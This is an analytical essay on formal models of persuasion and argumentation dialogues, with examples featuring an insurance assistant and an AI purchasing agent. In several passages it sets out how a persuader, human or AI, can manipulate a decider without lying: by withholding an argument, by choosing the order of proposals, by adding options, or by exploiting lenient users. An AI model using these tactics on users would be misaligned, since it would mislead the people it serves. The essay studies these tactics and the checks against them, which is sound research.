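Prakken's main example is a conversation between Paul and Olga. Paul claims his car is safe, and Olga asks why. He says it has an airbag. Olga concedes this but claims the car is still not safe. When Paul asks why, she cites newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that newspapers have reported this, but adds that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga does not defend the newspapers but argues instead that the car is unsafe because its top speed is very high, and Paul retracts his claim.

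Olga's two counterarguments are rebuttals because they support the opposite conclusion. Paul's remark about newspapers is an undercutter because it accepts that the reports exist but denies that they prove anything. By the end, both speakers are committed to the claims that the airbag and the reports exist. Paul is also committed to the claim that newspapers are unreliable, and Olga to the claims that the car has a high top speed and is unsafe.

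Prakken's system defines who is ahead at any point. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise at least one attack on it is in, and the move is out. A move that nobody has answered is in. The proponent is ahead when the opening claim is in. Paul is ahead after his opening claim, and Olga is ahead once she asks why. The airbag argument puts Paul ahead again because it makes her question out and his claim in. The newspaper reports make the airbag argument out, his attack on newspapers makes it in again, and the top speed makes it out once more. Olga could have mentioned the top speed much earlier, and then Paul would have had two attacks to answer.

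A dialogue ends when the player whose turn it is has no legal move. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, it also ends as soon as the parties agree. The proponent wins if both are then committed to the topic, and the opponent wins if neither is. Olga wins because Paul gives up, whether or not the car is safe. In other systems a third party decides, as when a court convicts someone who still claims to be innocent.

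Two-person persuasion is a zero-sum game because one party's win is the other's loss. Prakken suggests that this may be the main difference between persuasion and information seeking, deliberation or inquiry. Only the contest over the topic is zero-sum, however. In the running example, if A is the better policy, the user benefits from losing the argument.

### Strict and permissive rules

Theorists disagree about how much the rules should demand. Walton and Krabbe's system requires each party to answer every claim and reason in the other's last turn, including unstated premises. Paul's remark about the airbag relies on the unstated premise that cars with airbags are safe. If Olga concedes this premise, her concessions imply that Paul's car is safe, and she must either concede that too or withdraw an earlier concession. The system forbids counterarguments, so she cannot bring up the newspapers.

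Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud designed a stricter system, in which each agent follows a fixed standard for what it may assert and what it must accept. For example, a cautious agent accepts a claim if it can construct an argument for it and cannot construct a stronger argument against it. Dialogues under these rules are short and always end. However, agents reason from each other's commitments as well as their own beliefs, and Prakken shows that this can go wrong. Suppose White believes q, and also that q implies p, while Black believes q is false. White claims p. The claim is now one of White's commitments, so Black can use it as an argument for p. She has no argument against p itself, so she has to concede. If she had been able to ask why, White would have had to bring up q, which she could have disputed.

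In the insurance example, this would happen if the assistant said "A suits you better" and the user, having no direct objection, accepted it without hearing the assistant's reason, which the user knows to be false. Prakken proposes that agents should reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or should take the reliability of the source into account.

His own system gives the parties much more freedom. They can postpone a reply or return to an earlier point and try something else. In one version, a move must be relevant, meaning that defeating its target would make the speaker the current winner. This freedom means that dialogues can become very long and that a party can avoid losing simply by continuing to attack.

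### Attack graphs

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simpler representation in 1995. An argument graph consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It ignores what the arguments say and who put them forward. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, illustrate it with a graph of three arguments, which an insurance conversation could produce:

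1. Choose policy A, because it costs less.
2. Choose policy B, because it covers floods.
3. Policy B's flood cover excludes basement flats, and the user lives in one.

Arguments 1 and 2 attack each other because the user can buy only one policy. Argument 3 attacks argument 2. A set of arguments is acceptable in Dung's sense if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks a member is attacked by some member of the set.

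There are several rules for choosing among acceptable sets. Under the most cautious, called grounded semantics, the user first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Nothing attacks argument 3, so the user accepts it and rejects argument 2. Argument 2 was the only attacker of argument 1, so the user also accepts argument 1 and chooses policy A. Without argument 3, both remaining arguments would have an attacker, and the user would accept neither. More permissive rules would then let the user accept either one, but not both.

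Value-based argumentation, a later version of Dung's graphs, adds preferences. As Hadoux and colleagues describe it, each argument promotes a value, each audience ranks the values, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Two users can therefore hear the same arguments and choose differently without either making a mistake. Suppose argument 1 promotes saving money, argument 2 promotes security, and nobody has mentioned basements. A user who cares more about money can ignore the attack on argument 1 and choose policy A, while a user who cares more about security can ignore the attack on argument 2 and choose policy B.

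### Facts that change and preferences that do not

In Atkinson and colleagues' model, dialogue adds to Bert's facts and leaves his weights of 6 for quality, 2 for a low price, 1 for closeness and 2 for a licence to serve alcohol as they were. With fixed weights it is possible to calculate when he has heard enough. He can stop as soon as

lead on the features checked so far > total weight of the features not yet checked

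because nothing he might still learn could then reverse the order of the restaurants. In the conversation with Wilma, he received six pieces of information before he agreed to go to the Thai Palace. He should have asked about quality first. The Thai Palace is good and Burger World is not, which gives it a lead of 6, and the other three features have a total weight of only 5.

Atkinson and colleagues prove that asking about features in descending order of weight minimises the expected number of questions if each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each option. They show that this order is also best in some other cases, including one where Bert already prefers one of the restaurants.

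All this assumes that Wilma answers fully. Atkinson and colleagues call that open persuasion, in which both parties want Bert to accept the proposal exactly when it follows from their combined knowledge and Bert's preferences. In partial persuasion, Wilma must still tell the truth, but she may leave out anything that would harm her case. She can succeed whenever some of her facts would convince Bert, even if all of them together would not.

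Bert's best strategy changes if he knows that Wilma is partial. He gains nothing by asking her what is good about Burger World, since she will keep quiet about it. He should also give Burger World some credit for features he cannot check. If he thinks it has an even chance of being good and an even chance of having a licence, its expected score is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The 6 points the Thai Palace gets for quality are then no longer decisive, and he still has reason to ask about its prices.

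This model separates facts from preferences more cleanly than people do in real life. Atkinson and colleagues assume that the two agents agree on whether a restaurant is near, or even whether it is good, and differ only in how much they care. But an assistant that calls policy A "good value" is both reporting a fact about its price and weighing that price against the cover. Other theorists let agents argue about preferences directly. In Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences*, agents can argue for preferring one argument to another, so they can also debate the priorities that settle a conflict.

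### Modelling the other party

A protocol determines which moves are legal, but a persuader also needs a strategy for choosing among them. Most strategies rely on an opponent model, a representation of what the other party believes or wants.

It might seem that a persuader should learn as much as it can from the other party's replies. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, found that this can backfire. In their model, the persuader asserts its beliefs one at a time in a fixed order. The responder believes everything it hears and says honestly, after each assertion, whether it is convinced. The persuader starts with a list of guesses about what the responder already believes. Black and Hunter compare three types of persuader:

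- An exhaustive persuader continues until the responder is convinced or it has nothing left to say.
- A basic persuader adds each assertion to all its guesses, and gives up when there is no guess under which it could still succeed.
- A smart persuader does the same, but it also discards any guess under which the responder should already have been convinced.

If one of the initial guesses is correct, all three persuaders succeed in the same cases, and the smart persuader wastes the least time on hopeless cases. If every guess is wrong, the smart persuader can do worst. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, the persuader has three wrong guesses, and its first assertion fails. Two of the guesses implied that the assertion would work, so the smart persuader discards them. Under the third, no further assertions would work, so the smart persuader gives up. The basic persuader keeps all three guesses,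 makes its next assertion and succeeds.

The exhaustive persuader, which ignores its model, succeeds whenever either of the others does. A salesman might still give up early to save time for the next customer, but an AI assistant that can hold thousands of conversations at once has less reason to. The formal model doesn't account for people tiring of being argued with, and an assistant that never gives up would probably lose some users who would have listened to a shorter case.

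Black and Hunter's persuaders use a model of the opponent only to decide when to stop. Black and Atkinson use such a model to select arguments, and they add a way for an agent to build up a model of the other's preferences.

### Two utility functions

Hunter and collaborators have developed automated persuasion systems, programs that argue with a person to change what the person believes or does. Many of these systems follow an asymmetric protocol in which the system can put forward any argument in its graph, and the user replies by choosing counterarguments from a menu. In Hadoux and colleagues' version, the user can also agree, or disagree without accepting any of the listed reasons. With a menu, the system does not have to interpret free text, but its designers write the user's objections.

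Since the menus are fixed in advance, the designers can draw all possible conversations as a tree. Biparty decision theory assigns two numbers to the end of each branch, the conversation's value to the system and its value to the user. In an example from *Compromises in Dialogical Argumentation*, by Donadello, Lirio de Souza and colleagues, the system urges a user to eat less red meat. The user can object that cutting down is too difficult or that they would miss the taste, and the system has two possible answers to each objection.

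| User's objection | System's answer | Value to the system | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too difficult | Do it gradually | 7 | 2 |
| Too difficult | Think of the health benefits | 5 | 5 |
| Would miss the taste | Switch to fish for some meals | 7 | 3 |
| Would miss the taste | Switch to white meat for some meals | 6 | 6 |

The standard strategy, called bimaximax, works backwards from the ends of the branches. The system picks the answer that is best for itself, so it would answer the first objection with gradual change and the second with fish. It predicts that the user will pick the objection that leads to the better result for the user, which is the second, worth 3 rather than 2. The predicted conversation therefore ends with fish, which is worth 7 to the system. Designers can multiply the values by a discount factor at each step, so that the system favours shorter conversations.

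Donadello and colleagues object that bimaximax maximises only the system's utility when it is the system's turn. A user who dislikes fish may ignore the suggestion to eat it, leaving their diet unchanged. They propose that the system instead maximise a combination of the two utilities, such as the average. It would then answer the second objection with white meat, which is worth 6 to each party. Compared with bimaximax, this gives the system 1 less and the user 3 more.

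They tested this idea on simulated users who accept an argument if its value to them reaches a personal threshold. One set of simulations contained no arguments that were very good for both parties. In the shortest conversation trees in that set, users with medium thresholds accepted 28% of the arguments chosen by bimaximax and 89% of those chosen by averaging. The comparison was bound to favour strategies that give users more, because the simulation defines acceptance by an argument's value to the user, and it did not test whether people behave this way.

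Averaging also lowered the average value of the chosen arguments for the system from 7.9 to 4.9, and raised it for the user from 4.1 to 7.8. If an argument that the user rejects is worth nothing to the system, multiplying the system's values by the acceptance rates gives a rough estimate of how much it gains from each strategy. With medium thresholds, averaging gives the system about 4.4 and bimaximax about 2.2. With low thresholds, where users accept most of what they hear, bimaximax gives about 5.6 and averaging about 4.8. A system designed only to maximize its own results would therefore compromise with demanding users and exploit easy-going ones. It would need to predict refusals correctly, but it could do so without giving the user's welfare any weight.

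To apply either strategy, the system must know the user's utilities. *Machine Learning for Utility Prediction in Argument-Based Computational Persuasion* (Donadello, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) estimates them from questionnaires that earlier users filled in. One of its methods sorts those users into clusters and learns which questions best distinguish the clusters. In the paper's diet example, a new user rates only fish and white meat. If both ratings are high, the system places the user among people who like animal protein and fills in the two missing ratings with that group's averages. In simulations and in a case study on healthy eating, this method worked better than one that could not choose its questions.

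### Experiments with people

Hadoux and colleagues tested whether choosing arguments to suit the listener persuades real people. They drew on newspapers and online forums to write 146 arguments for and against the £9,000 annual fee that most British universities charged, and arranged the arguments in two graphs, one for each side. They recruited people online to rate how much they believed each argument and to say which concerns it touched on, such as student finances or fairness. Another 110 people ranked the concerns and took a short personality test, so that the system could predict a new user's priorities from personality and background.

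In the main experiment, 245 British participants moved a slider between −3 and 3 to show how strongly they opposed or supported abolishing the fee. A chatbot then argued against their view, and they moved the slider again. For 119 participants, the chatbot chose at random from the available counterarguments. For the other 126, it used its model of the participant's beliefs and concerns and simulated 1,000 possible continuations of the conversation before choosing.

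| | Tailored arguments | Random arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the chatbot's position | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Participants who moved towards it | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Participants who moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Participants who did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |

The average movement in both groups was less than 3% of the scale's 6-point range, and the groups differed by 0.023 points. Hadoux and colleagues concluded that tailoring helps because they found a statistically significant change only among participants who heard tailored arguments. That does not establish a difference between the groups, and with averages this close there may not be one. They themselves call the results modest. The abstract of their preprint described the tailored system as superior, but the abstract of the journal version, *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, says only that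 the study compares the two systems.

*Comfort or safety?* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2019) reports a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment. A system that chose arguments based on the concerns that mattered most to each of 100 participants was more persuasive than one that chose at random.

The fee experiment is better evidence about Dung's acceptance rules than about tailoring. In 104 of the 126 tailored conversations, the chatbot answered every objection the participant raised. Under the standard rules, all those participants should have accepted its conclusion. On average they moved 0.165 points toward it, and more than a third moved away from it. Hadoux and colleagues had expected something like this, which is why they used the graph only to track the arguments and predicted people's reactions by other means. Many participants presumably already had firm views on tuition fees. People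 might be easier to persuade about an insurance policy they have never thought about.

### Manipulation within the rules

Researchers have also used game theory to study manipulation in argument graphs, but Hadoux and colleagues note that this work mostly concerns single-step games without dialogue. To discuss manipulation in a dialogue, we need a standard for a fair outcome, which Atkinson and colleagues' definition of open persuasion can provide. We could then say that a persuader manipulates the decider by getting them to accept a conclusion they would not accept if all the arguments known to either party were in the open.

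By this definition, a persuader can manipulate without saying anything false. Suppose the insurance graph has a fourth argument, known only to the assistant, that policy B's insurer will include basement flats on request at no extra cost. This argument attacks argument 3. If the assistant mentions it, the user accepts it and rejects argument 3, which leaves arguments 1 and 2 attacking each other with nothing to decide between them. If the assistant keeps quiet, the user accepts argument 1 and buys policy A. Argument 3 is true, because the standard cover does exclude basements, but it is misleading without the fourth argument.

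Grossman's buyers would not be misled by this. They know that the seller has counted the apples and could state the number, so they treat silence as bad news. An acceptance rule such as grounded semantics treats an argument that nobody has attacked as if it had no defects. A suspicious user could add the argument that an assistant with a commission on policy A would not mention a remedy for policy B's exclusions. This would undercut argument 3, much as Paul undercut the newspaper reports, and return the user to a deadlock between the two policies. But the user could raise the same objection to a complete and honest warning, and an assistant that cannot overcome it is not much better off than one limited to cheap talk.

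Lying is harder for the rules to prevent. Prakken distinguishes protocols that depend only on what the parties have said from protocols that also refer to their private beliefs. Only the second kind can forbid insincere claims, and an outside observer can't enforce such a rule without seeing the parties' beliefs. In one of his examples of the first kind, the proponent is losing and recovers by citing a reason that is not among its own beliefs. The protocol allows this, but the opponent can ask why, and the proponent must then support the reason or risk falling behind again. This protects an opponent who thinks to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who consults an assistant because they know little about insurance may think to ask but be unable to judge the answer.

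A persuader can also collect harmless-looking concessions until they add up to something the other party would have refused to concede. Prakken describes a prosecutor questioning a witness who says that the suspect was at home with them that day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and then whether the day fell in the summer holiday. The questions seem irrelevant but are meant to trap the witness in a contradiction. A strict rule of relevance would block them, along with honest questions whose point emerges only later. Walton and Krabbe's system allows both kinds of question, but it also lets the witness retract a concession after seeing where it leads.

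Finally, the designers of a menu can leave out the objection that matters most to a user. In the fee experiment, participants disagreed with the chatbot and rejected all the listed reasons in 15% of the tailored conversations and 18% of the random ones. Hadoux and colleagues concluded that their graphs needed more arguments, but a company that wanted to sell policy A would have less reason to add them.

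## The view that a discussion is a series of proposals with reasons

A persuader who leaves nothing out can still steer a discussion by choosing the order in which options and reasons come up. Chung and Duggan's model makes this order explicit. It describes democratic deliberation, in which citizens are supposed to settle on a policy by exchanging reasons they all accept. The model has no separate persuader and decider, so applying it to a conversation between the two is an interpretation. It fits a decider who accepts several kinds of reason, such as price and quality, but has not settled how much each one counts.

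### Positions, arguments and protocols

Positions are the options under discussion. For each pair of positions, the model lists the arguments that favour one over the other. An argument here is a type of reason, such as price, however it is worded. No argument can favour both position x over position y and y over x.

Some of Chung and Duggan's results also require arguments to be total, transitive or both. A total argument favours one of the two positions in every pair. A transitive argument that favours x over y and y over z also favours x over z. An argument with both properties ranks all the positions.

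Take a company that is choosing between three laptops, x, y and z, on three grounds:

| | Battery life (a) | Price (b) | Speed (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z |
| Second | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

Laptop x is better than y on battery life and speed, but y is better on price. Each laptop is better than each of the others on at least one criterion. In Chung and Duggan's example, which has the same structure, a couple compare three cars by fuel economy, cost and performance.

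A protocol is a sequence of proposals, each pairing a position with an argument, such as "x, for its battery life". At any time one position is the status quo, and each proposal challenges it. The model's three modes of deliberation differ in when a challenge succeeds and who chooses the protocol.

### Myopic discussion

In a myopic discussion, a proposal succeeds whenever its argument favours the new position over the status quo, whatever has happened before. Starting from z, the company could go through these six rounds:

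| Round | Status quo | Proposal | New status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y, for its battery life | y |
| 2 | y | x, for its battery life | x |
| 3 | x | z, for its price | z |
| 4 | z | y, for its price | y |
| 5 | y | x, for its speed | x |
| 6 | x | z, for its speed | z |

After six rounds the company is back at z, and the discussion can repeat forever. Every step is an improvement in the respect that the speaker mentions.

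Chung and Duggan assume that the number of positions is finite and that the protocol is open, meaning that every proposal that could succeed against some position keeps coming up. They prove that a myopic discussion can then settle only on a position that no argument counts against. If the company had settled on x, for example, somebody would eventually propose z again because of its price, and z would replace x. There is an argument against each of the three laptops, so the company never settles on one.

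A discussion of this kind can also return repeatedly to bad options. Suppose there are four positions and two arguments. From best to worst, one argument ranks the positions p, q, r, s and the other ranks them q, r, s, p. Both put s below q and r. Yet the discussion can move from r to q on either argument, from q to p on the first, from p to s on the second, and from s back to r on either. Chung and Duggan show that, with total arguments, a myopic discussion always ends up in a set they call the top cycle. A position belongs to this set if, wherever a chain of successful proposals leads from it, another chain leads back. They also show that under some protocol the discussion keeps visiting every member of the set forever. In this example, all four positions are members, including s.

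### Constructive discussion

Constructive discussion adds the rule that once an argument has justified a position as the status quo, people can use it to propose another position only if it ranks the new one higher. Suppose y ranks above z on price. If the company has chosen z for its price, somebody can later propose y for the same reason, but once the company has chosen y for its price, nobody can use price to bring back z.

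With a finite number of positions and transitive arguments, a constructive discussion always settles, because each argument can only move up its own ranking, which has a top. In the laptop example, each argument can change the status quo at most twice, so at most six changes are possible. If the arguments are also total, the final position is the top-ranked one for some argument. If the last argument to change the status quo ranked anything higher than the position it brought in, an open protocol would eventually produce a proposal for that higher position, and it would succeed. So the discussion cannot end at a position like s, which another position beats on every argument.

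Which top-ranked position wins depends on the order. The following protocols work from any starting point:

| First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, for its price | z, for its speed | x, for its battery life | x |
| x, for its battery life | z, for its speed | y, for its price | y |
| y, for its price | x, for its battery life | z, for its speed | z |

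Each proposal uses up an argument by matching it with the position it ranks first. After three proposals, no argument supports a better position, so the last one stays. The same method works in general. Chung and Duggan prove that with finitely many positions and total, transitive arguments, a constructive discussion can end at any position that some argument ranks first, and only at such positions. They connect this result to the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson's 1997 suspicion that the outcome of political debate depends heavily on who speaks when and on when the debate stops.

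The assumption that arguments are total matters because whoever fills the gaps in an argument can add to the possible outcomes. Chung and Duggan discuss a choice between a house and two flats, in which the speed of the lift cannot count for or against the house. They replace the argument "has a faster lift" with "has a faster lift or, if that does not apply, more floor space", which ranks all three homes and puts the house first because it is the largest. The house is also first on floor space alone, so the discussion always ends there. But if the fallback were distance from the city centre and the flats were more central, the flat with the faster lift would come first on the new argument, and a constructive discussion could end at that flat.

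### Debate

In the third mode, two participants with fixed and exactly opposed preferences choose the protocol as they go. They take turns, know all previous moves, and may propose any position with any argument, as long as they follow the rule of constructive discussion. Each cares only about the final position. In the laptop example, suppose an employee likes x best, then y, then z, while a finance officer likes z best, then y, then x.

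Chung and Duggan prove that with finitely many positions and total, transitive arguments, every equilibrium of this game leads to the same position, whatever the initial status quo. When the number of arguments is odd, this is the middle position in a list of each argument's top-ranked position, ordered by one participant's preferences. Here the list is x, y, z, so the debate ends at y.

The employee speaks first. If she proposes x for its battery life, she uses up the only argument that could have secured her favourite. The finance officer can then propose y for its price, which leaves only speed, and that argument leads to z, the employee's least favourite. So she does better to propose z for its speed first. This puts the finance officer's favourite in the lead, but it uses up the argument for z before that argument can settle the outcome.

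The finance officer now has the same problem. If he does nothing, the employee can propose y because of its price and later propose x because of its battery life. He therefore proposes x because of its battery life himself. Price is then the only reason left, and he will use it to replace x with y unless the employee does so first.

The proof extends this reasoning to any number of arguments. Each participant removes the argument whose top-ranked position they like least, so the list shrinks from both ends until only the middle is left. With an even number of arguments, there may be two middle positions, and the first speaker gets the one they prefer. All equilibria end at the same position because one participant's gain is always the other's loss, which fixes the outcome each can guarantee.

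Chung and Duggan think debate does the most to justify a decision, because the outcome doesn't depend on the starting point, is fully supported by at least one argument, and requires similar concessions from both sides. The outcome does depend on who is debating. If the employee liked y best, then x, then z, and the finance officer had the opposite preferences, the same arguments would lead to x. It also depends on how people divide up the arguments. If battery life counted as two arguments, capacity and charging time, and both ranked x first, the list in the original debate would become x, x, y, z. The employee, speaking first, would then get x. The model takes the arguments as given, so it does not cover a dispute over whether capacity and charging time are separate reasons.

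### Who sets the order

Suppose the employee now makes every proposal to an AI purchasing agent that has been told to consider battery life, price and speed, but not how to weigh them. If the agent compares each proposal with the current leader on whichever ground the employee mentions, the conversation is a myopic discussion, and the employee can get any of the three laptops by stopping at the right moment. With other options and arguments, the employee could even get a laptop that is worse than another on every ground, like s in the earlier example.

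An agent that remembers which grounds have already justified a proposal would follow the constructive rule. The employee could no longer lead it in circles, but could still steer it to x, y or z. To get x, the employee would first argue for y on price and for z on speed, which the agent might take for even-handedness. With other options, the employee could even leave the agent with a laptop like s, by stopping before anyone proposes a better one. The guarantee against such outcomes depends on an open protocol. The constructive rule also makes the steering permanent. In a myopic discussion, a colleague who joined later could reopen the question by pointing out that z is cheaper than x. Under the constructive rule, price can't be used to justify z because it has already justified y.

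The order of proposals no longer determines the outcome if the agent has one complete ranking. For example, if each laptop gets two points for coming first on a ground and one point for coming second, and price counts double, then laptop y has 5 points, z has 4 and x has 3. An agent that always keeps the higher-scoring laptop will end with y, whatever order the employee proposes them in. If the three grounds count equally, however, each laptop has 3 points, and the agent needs a rule for breaking ties. If it keeps the first of several equally good options, the employee can get it to choose x by proposing x first.

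Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study deciders who see options one after another and choose one. They show that order can affect the choice only when options tie for best, provided that dividing a list into two parts, choosing from each, and then choosing between the two winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that a decider who meets this condition must have a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and must always take either the first or the last of the options tied for best.

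This still leaves room for steering, because a decider may treat many options as tied. For example, an agent satisfies the condition if it treats all laptops that meet its requirements as equally good and accepts the first one proposed. The employee can therefore get the adequate laptop they prefer by proposing it before any other adequate laptop comes up.

Rubinstein and Salant also describe deciders who are affected by order in other ways. Some compare every option with the first one, and some give a bonus to whatever they currently hold. Consider an agent with a bonus of 2 and options worth 5, 7 and 8. If it already holds the 7, which then counts as 9, it refuses the 8. If it holds the 5, which then counts as 7, it refuses the 7 and accepts the 8. An employee who wants the agent to choose the 7 should therefore propose it first. The agent's utilities can be fixed in all these cases, so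 a designer who wants to prevent steering by order has to specify how the agent compares options as well as what it values.

### Groups without a single ranking

A group may have no consistent ranking of the options even if all its members do. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who makes all the proposals to a group that decides by majority vote. In each round, the chair proposes an alternative to the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. The group adopts whatever wins the last vote.

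Their example has four options, numbered here from the chair's favourite to least favourite. A majority prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4, but a majority also prefers 4 to 1. The default is 4. If members vote each time for whichever option they like better, the chair can propose 3, then 2, then 1, and win every vote. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a chair can lead such voters to any outcome when the set of possible policies is rich enough.

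Earlier work found that voters who think ahead can limit what a chair gets if the chair must announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance. In this example, such a chair could get option 2 but not option 1. Ali and colleagues found that thinking ahead no longer protects voters if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

With one round left, the chair proposes the best option for herself that a majority prefers to the default. She proposes option 3 if the default is 4, option 2 if it is 3, and option 1 if it is 2. If voters reject option 3 in the first of three rounds, the default stays at 4, and the two remaining rounds move it to 3 and then to 2. If they accept option 3, the remaining rounds move the default to 2 and then to 1. A majority prefers 1 to 2, so the first proposal passes.

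Ali and colleagues call a group's problem "manipulable" if, for every option other than the chair's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that, with enough rounds, the chair gets her favourite option in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default, if and only if the problem is manipulable. They also show that a problem is manipulable if the group can attach payments to a policy. The result also requires a known last round. They cite earlier work in which unlimited opportunities for reconsideration severely weakened the chair.

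No proposal can move an individual decider with a complete, transitive ranking away from their best option, so the condition holds only if the proposer and the decider have the same favourite. Extra rounds don't help the proposer either. Any option the decider would accept in a later round is one they also prefer to the original default, so the proposer could have offered it at the start.

### Leaving options out

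Even with a complete ranking, a decider can choose only from the options it knows about. Suppose the purchasing agent values keeping the company's old laptops at 4, x at 5, z at 6 and y at 9. An employee who wants x and makes all the proposals can get it by proposing only x. The agent approves x because 5 is more than 4, and never learns that it could have had y. If anyone mentions y, before or after x, the agent chooses y.

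The employee has not lied or changed what the agent values, and everything the employee said about x may be complete and accurate. Scepticism about silence protected Grossman's buyers, but it is less useful here because the agent can't buy a laptop it can't identify, even if it suspects that the employee knows of others. The agent would do more to prevent this kind of steering by searching suppliers' catalogues itself than by examining the case for x more closely.

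A persuader can also try to change the agent's beliefs. If the employee convinces the agent that the batteries in y and z often fail within a year, the agent may choose x even when it knows about every option. If the claim is true, the employee has helped the agent. A persuader can steer an agent that has a complete, fixed ranking of outcomes and a sound way of comparing options only by changing which options it knows about, changing what it believes, or influencing how it chooses between equally ranked options. A persuader may do two of these at once, such as changing the agent's beliefs while seeming only to add an option.

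### An adviser who adds options

In *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, Kampik and Nieves (2019) look for a way to detect this. In their consultant model, a decider shows an adviser its argument graph, and the adviser returns a larger one. The adviser may add arguments and attacks, but may not add or remove attacks between existing arguments. The decider can accept or reject the new graph.

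They distinguish changes that only add options from changes that revise the decider's beliefs about existing options. A dishonest adviser may present a revision of beliefs as a mere addition of options. In their example, with purchases filled in, a company can buy new laptops, buy new monitors, or keep its old equipment. Each purchase attacks the option of keeping the old equipment, and nothing attacks either purchase, so the company buys both.

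The adviser then adds three options, d, e and f. Option d attacks both the monitors and f, f attacks e, and e attacks d. Grounded semantics accepts none of the new options because they attack one another in a circle. It also no longer accepts the monitors, since d attacks them and no accepted argument defeats d, so the company now buys only the laptops.

To catch this, the decider compares its choices before and after someone adds new options. If it chooses none of the new options, its choice should stay the same. Kampik and Nieves take this test from economics, where it is called reference independence. The company first chose laptops and monitors. It now chooses only laptops, although monitors are still available and it has chosen nothing new, so it fails the test and can go back to its original decision.

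Kampik and Nieves show that most standard rules for accepting arguments can fail in this way, and that adding explicit preferences to the graph does not prevent this. They also show that many of the standard rules pass the test if the new arguments create no circles of attack and no path of attacks leads to them from an existing circle. The decider can therefore look for circles first and compare its choices only if it finds one.

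### What the check misses

The test applies only when the decider accepts no new argument. Kampik and Nieves write that if the decider does accept one, its new preferences are "by definition" consistent with its old ones. This leaves a large gap. Suppose the purchasing agent's graph contains an argument for y that attacks an argument for x, so the agent chooses y. The employee then adds an argument for a docking station, which attacks y because the station supposedly does not work with that laptop. Nothing attacks the new argument, so the agent accepts it, rejects y and buys x. The employee passes both stages of the check because the graph has no circle and the agent has accepted something new.

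If the claim about compatibility is true and the docking station is worth having, the agent has done nothing wrong, because it can consistently prefer y to x and also prefer x with a docking station to y without one. But if the claim is false, the employee has used a new option to reverse the choice between two old ones, which is what the check was supposed to detect.

The same thing can happen to an agent that uses numbers instead of a graph. Suppose the agent values y at 9, and the employee proposes a new laptop, w, which is worth 7. The employee adds in passing that y's battery is unreliable, and the agent lowers its estimate of y to 6.5. It chooses w and passes the test, because w is new. Without the remark about the battery, it would have chosen y.

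A stricter check would compare how much the agent values every old option before and after each message. The agent's utilities are fixed, so if its estimate of y falls from 9 to 6.5, one of its beliefs must have changed, and the agent can ask for evidence about the battery. This works even if the agent's choice stays the same, so the employee can't avoid the check by first lowering the agent's estimate of y and introducing w later. The check can't establish whether the new belief is true.

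The original test can also raise false alarms. The company that stopped buying monitors may have been right to hesitate until it had resolved the conflict between d, e and f. Kampik and Nieves treat an undecided option as rejected because they want the decider to commit. In a later version of the problem, about which product to launch, the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) acknowledges that it would be better to delay the decision and gather more information.

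New options can also carry information about old ones. Kampik and Nieves cite a study of two brands of baked beans in a grocery store. When the store added a smaller can of the cheaper brand at the same price as the original can, that brand's share of sales rose from 19% to 33%, although hardly anybody bought the smaller can. If shoppers took the small can as a sign that the original was good value, they changed their beliefs, not their preferences, and some of them may have been right to do so. An adviser who adds an option may therefore change the decider's beliefs about the old options without making any claim about them.

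Neither check detects an omission. If the employee proposes x and never mentions y, the agent still values the old laptops at 4, so it has an ordinary reason to switch to something worth 5.

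## The view that persuasion works on how people interpret and reason

People often already know the relevant facts, and a persuader sways them by explaining those facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give two examples. In a trial, the prosecution and the defence build opposite cases from the same evidence. In a house sale, an estate agent tells a buyer that prices in an area are high because of the schools, and the buyer, who knew about both the prices and the schools, starts paying attention to schools. Kamenica and Gentzkow's decider would not need the estate agent, because a decider who reasons perfectly has already worked out what the facts imply. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) assume that people do not reason perfectly. Someone can know every fact that bears on refinancing a mortgage and still fail to see what follows. Akerlof, Holden and Li attribute this to a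 limit on how many pieces of information a person can connect at once.

### Stories that fit the data

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the decider has already seen some data, h, and has a prior, μ₀, over the states ω. The persuader proposes a model, m, which specifies how probable the data are in each state. The decider compares it with any other models on offer and adopts the one with the best fit:

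fit of m = Pr(h | m, μ₀) = sum over all states ω of μ₀(ω) × Pr(h | ω, m)

The decider then applies Bayes' rule as if the adopted model were true.

Their main example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumes, correctly, that the rate is the same for all the startups. This gives an estimated 57% chance that the sixth will succeed. A persuader then suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three results matter, and this raises the investor's estimate to 80%.

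The persuader's model is false, but it fits the data better. Under the true model, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7%. Under the persuader's model it is 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3%, because that model allows one success rate during the failures and another during the successes. Suppose the investor must put in 3 and gets back 5 if the startup succeeds. Under the persuader's model she expects to get back 4, so she invests, although the true average is 2.86.

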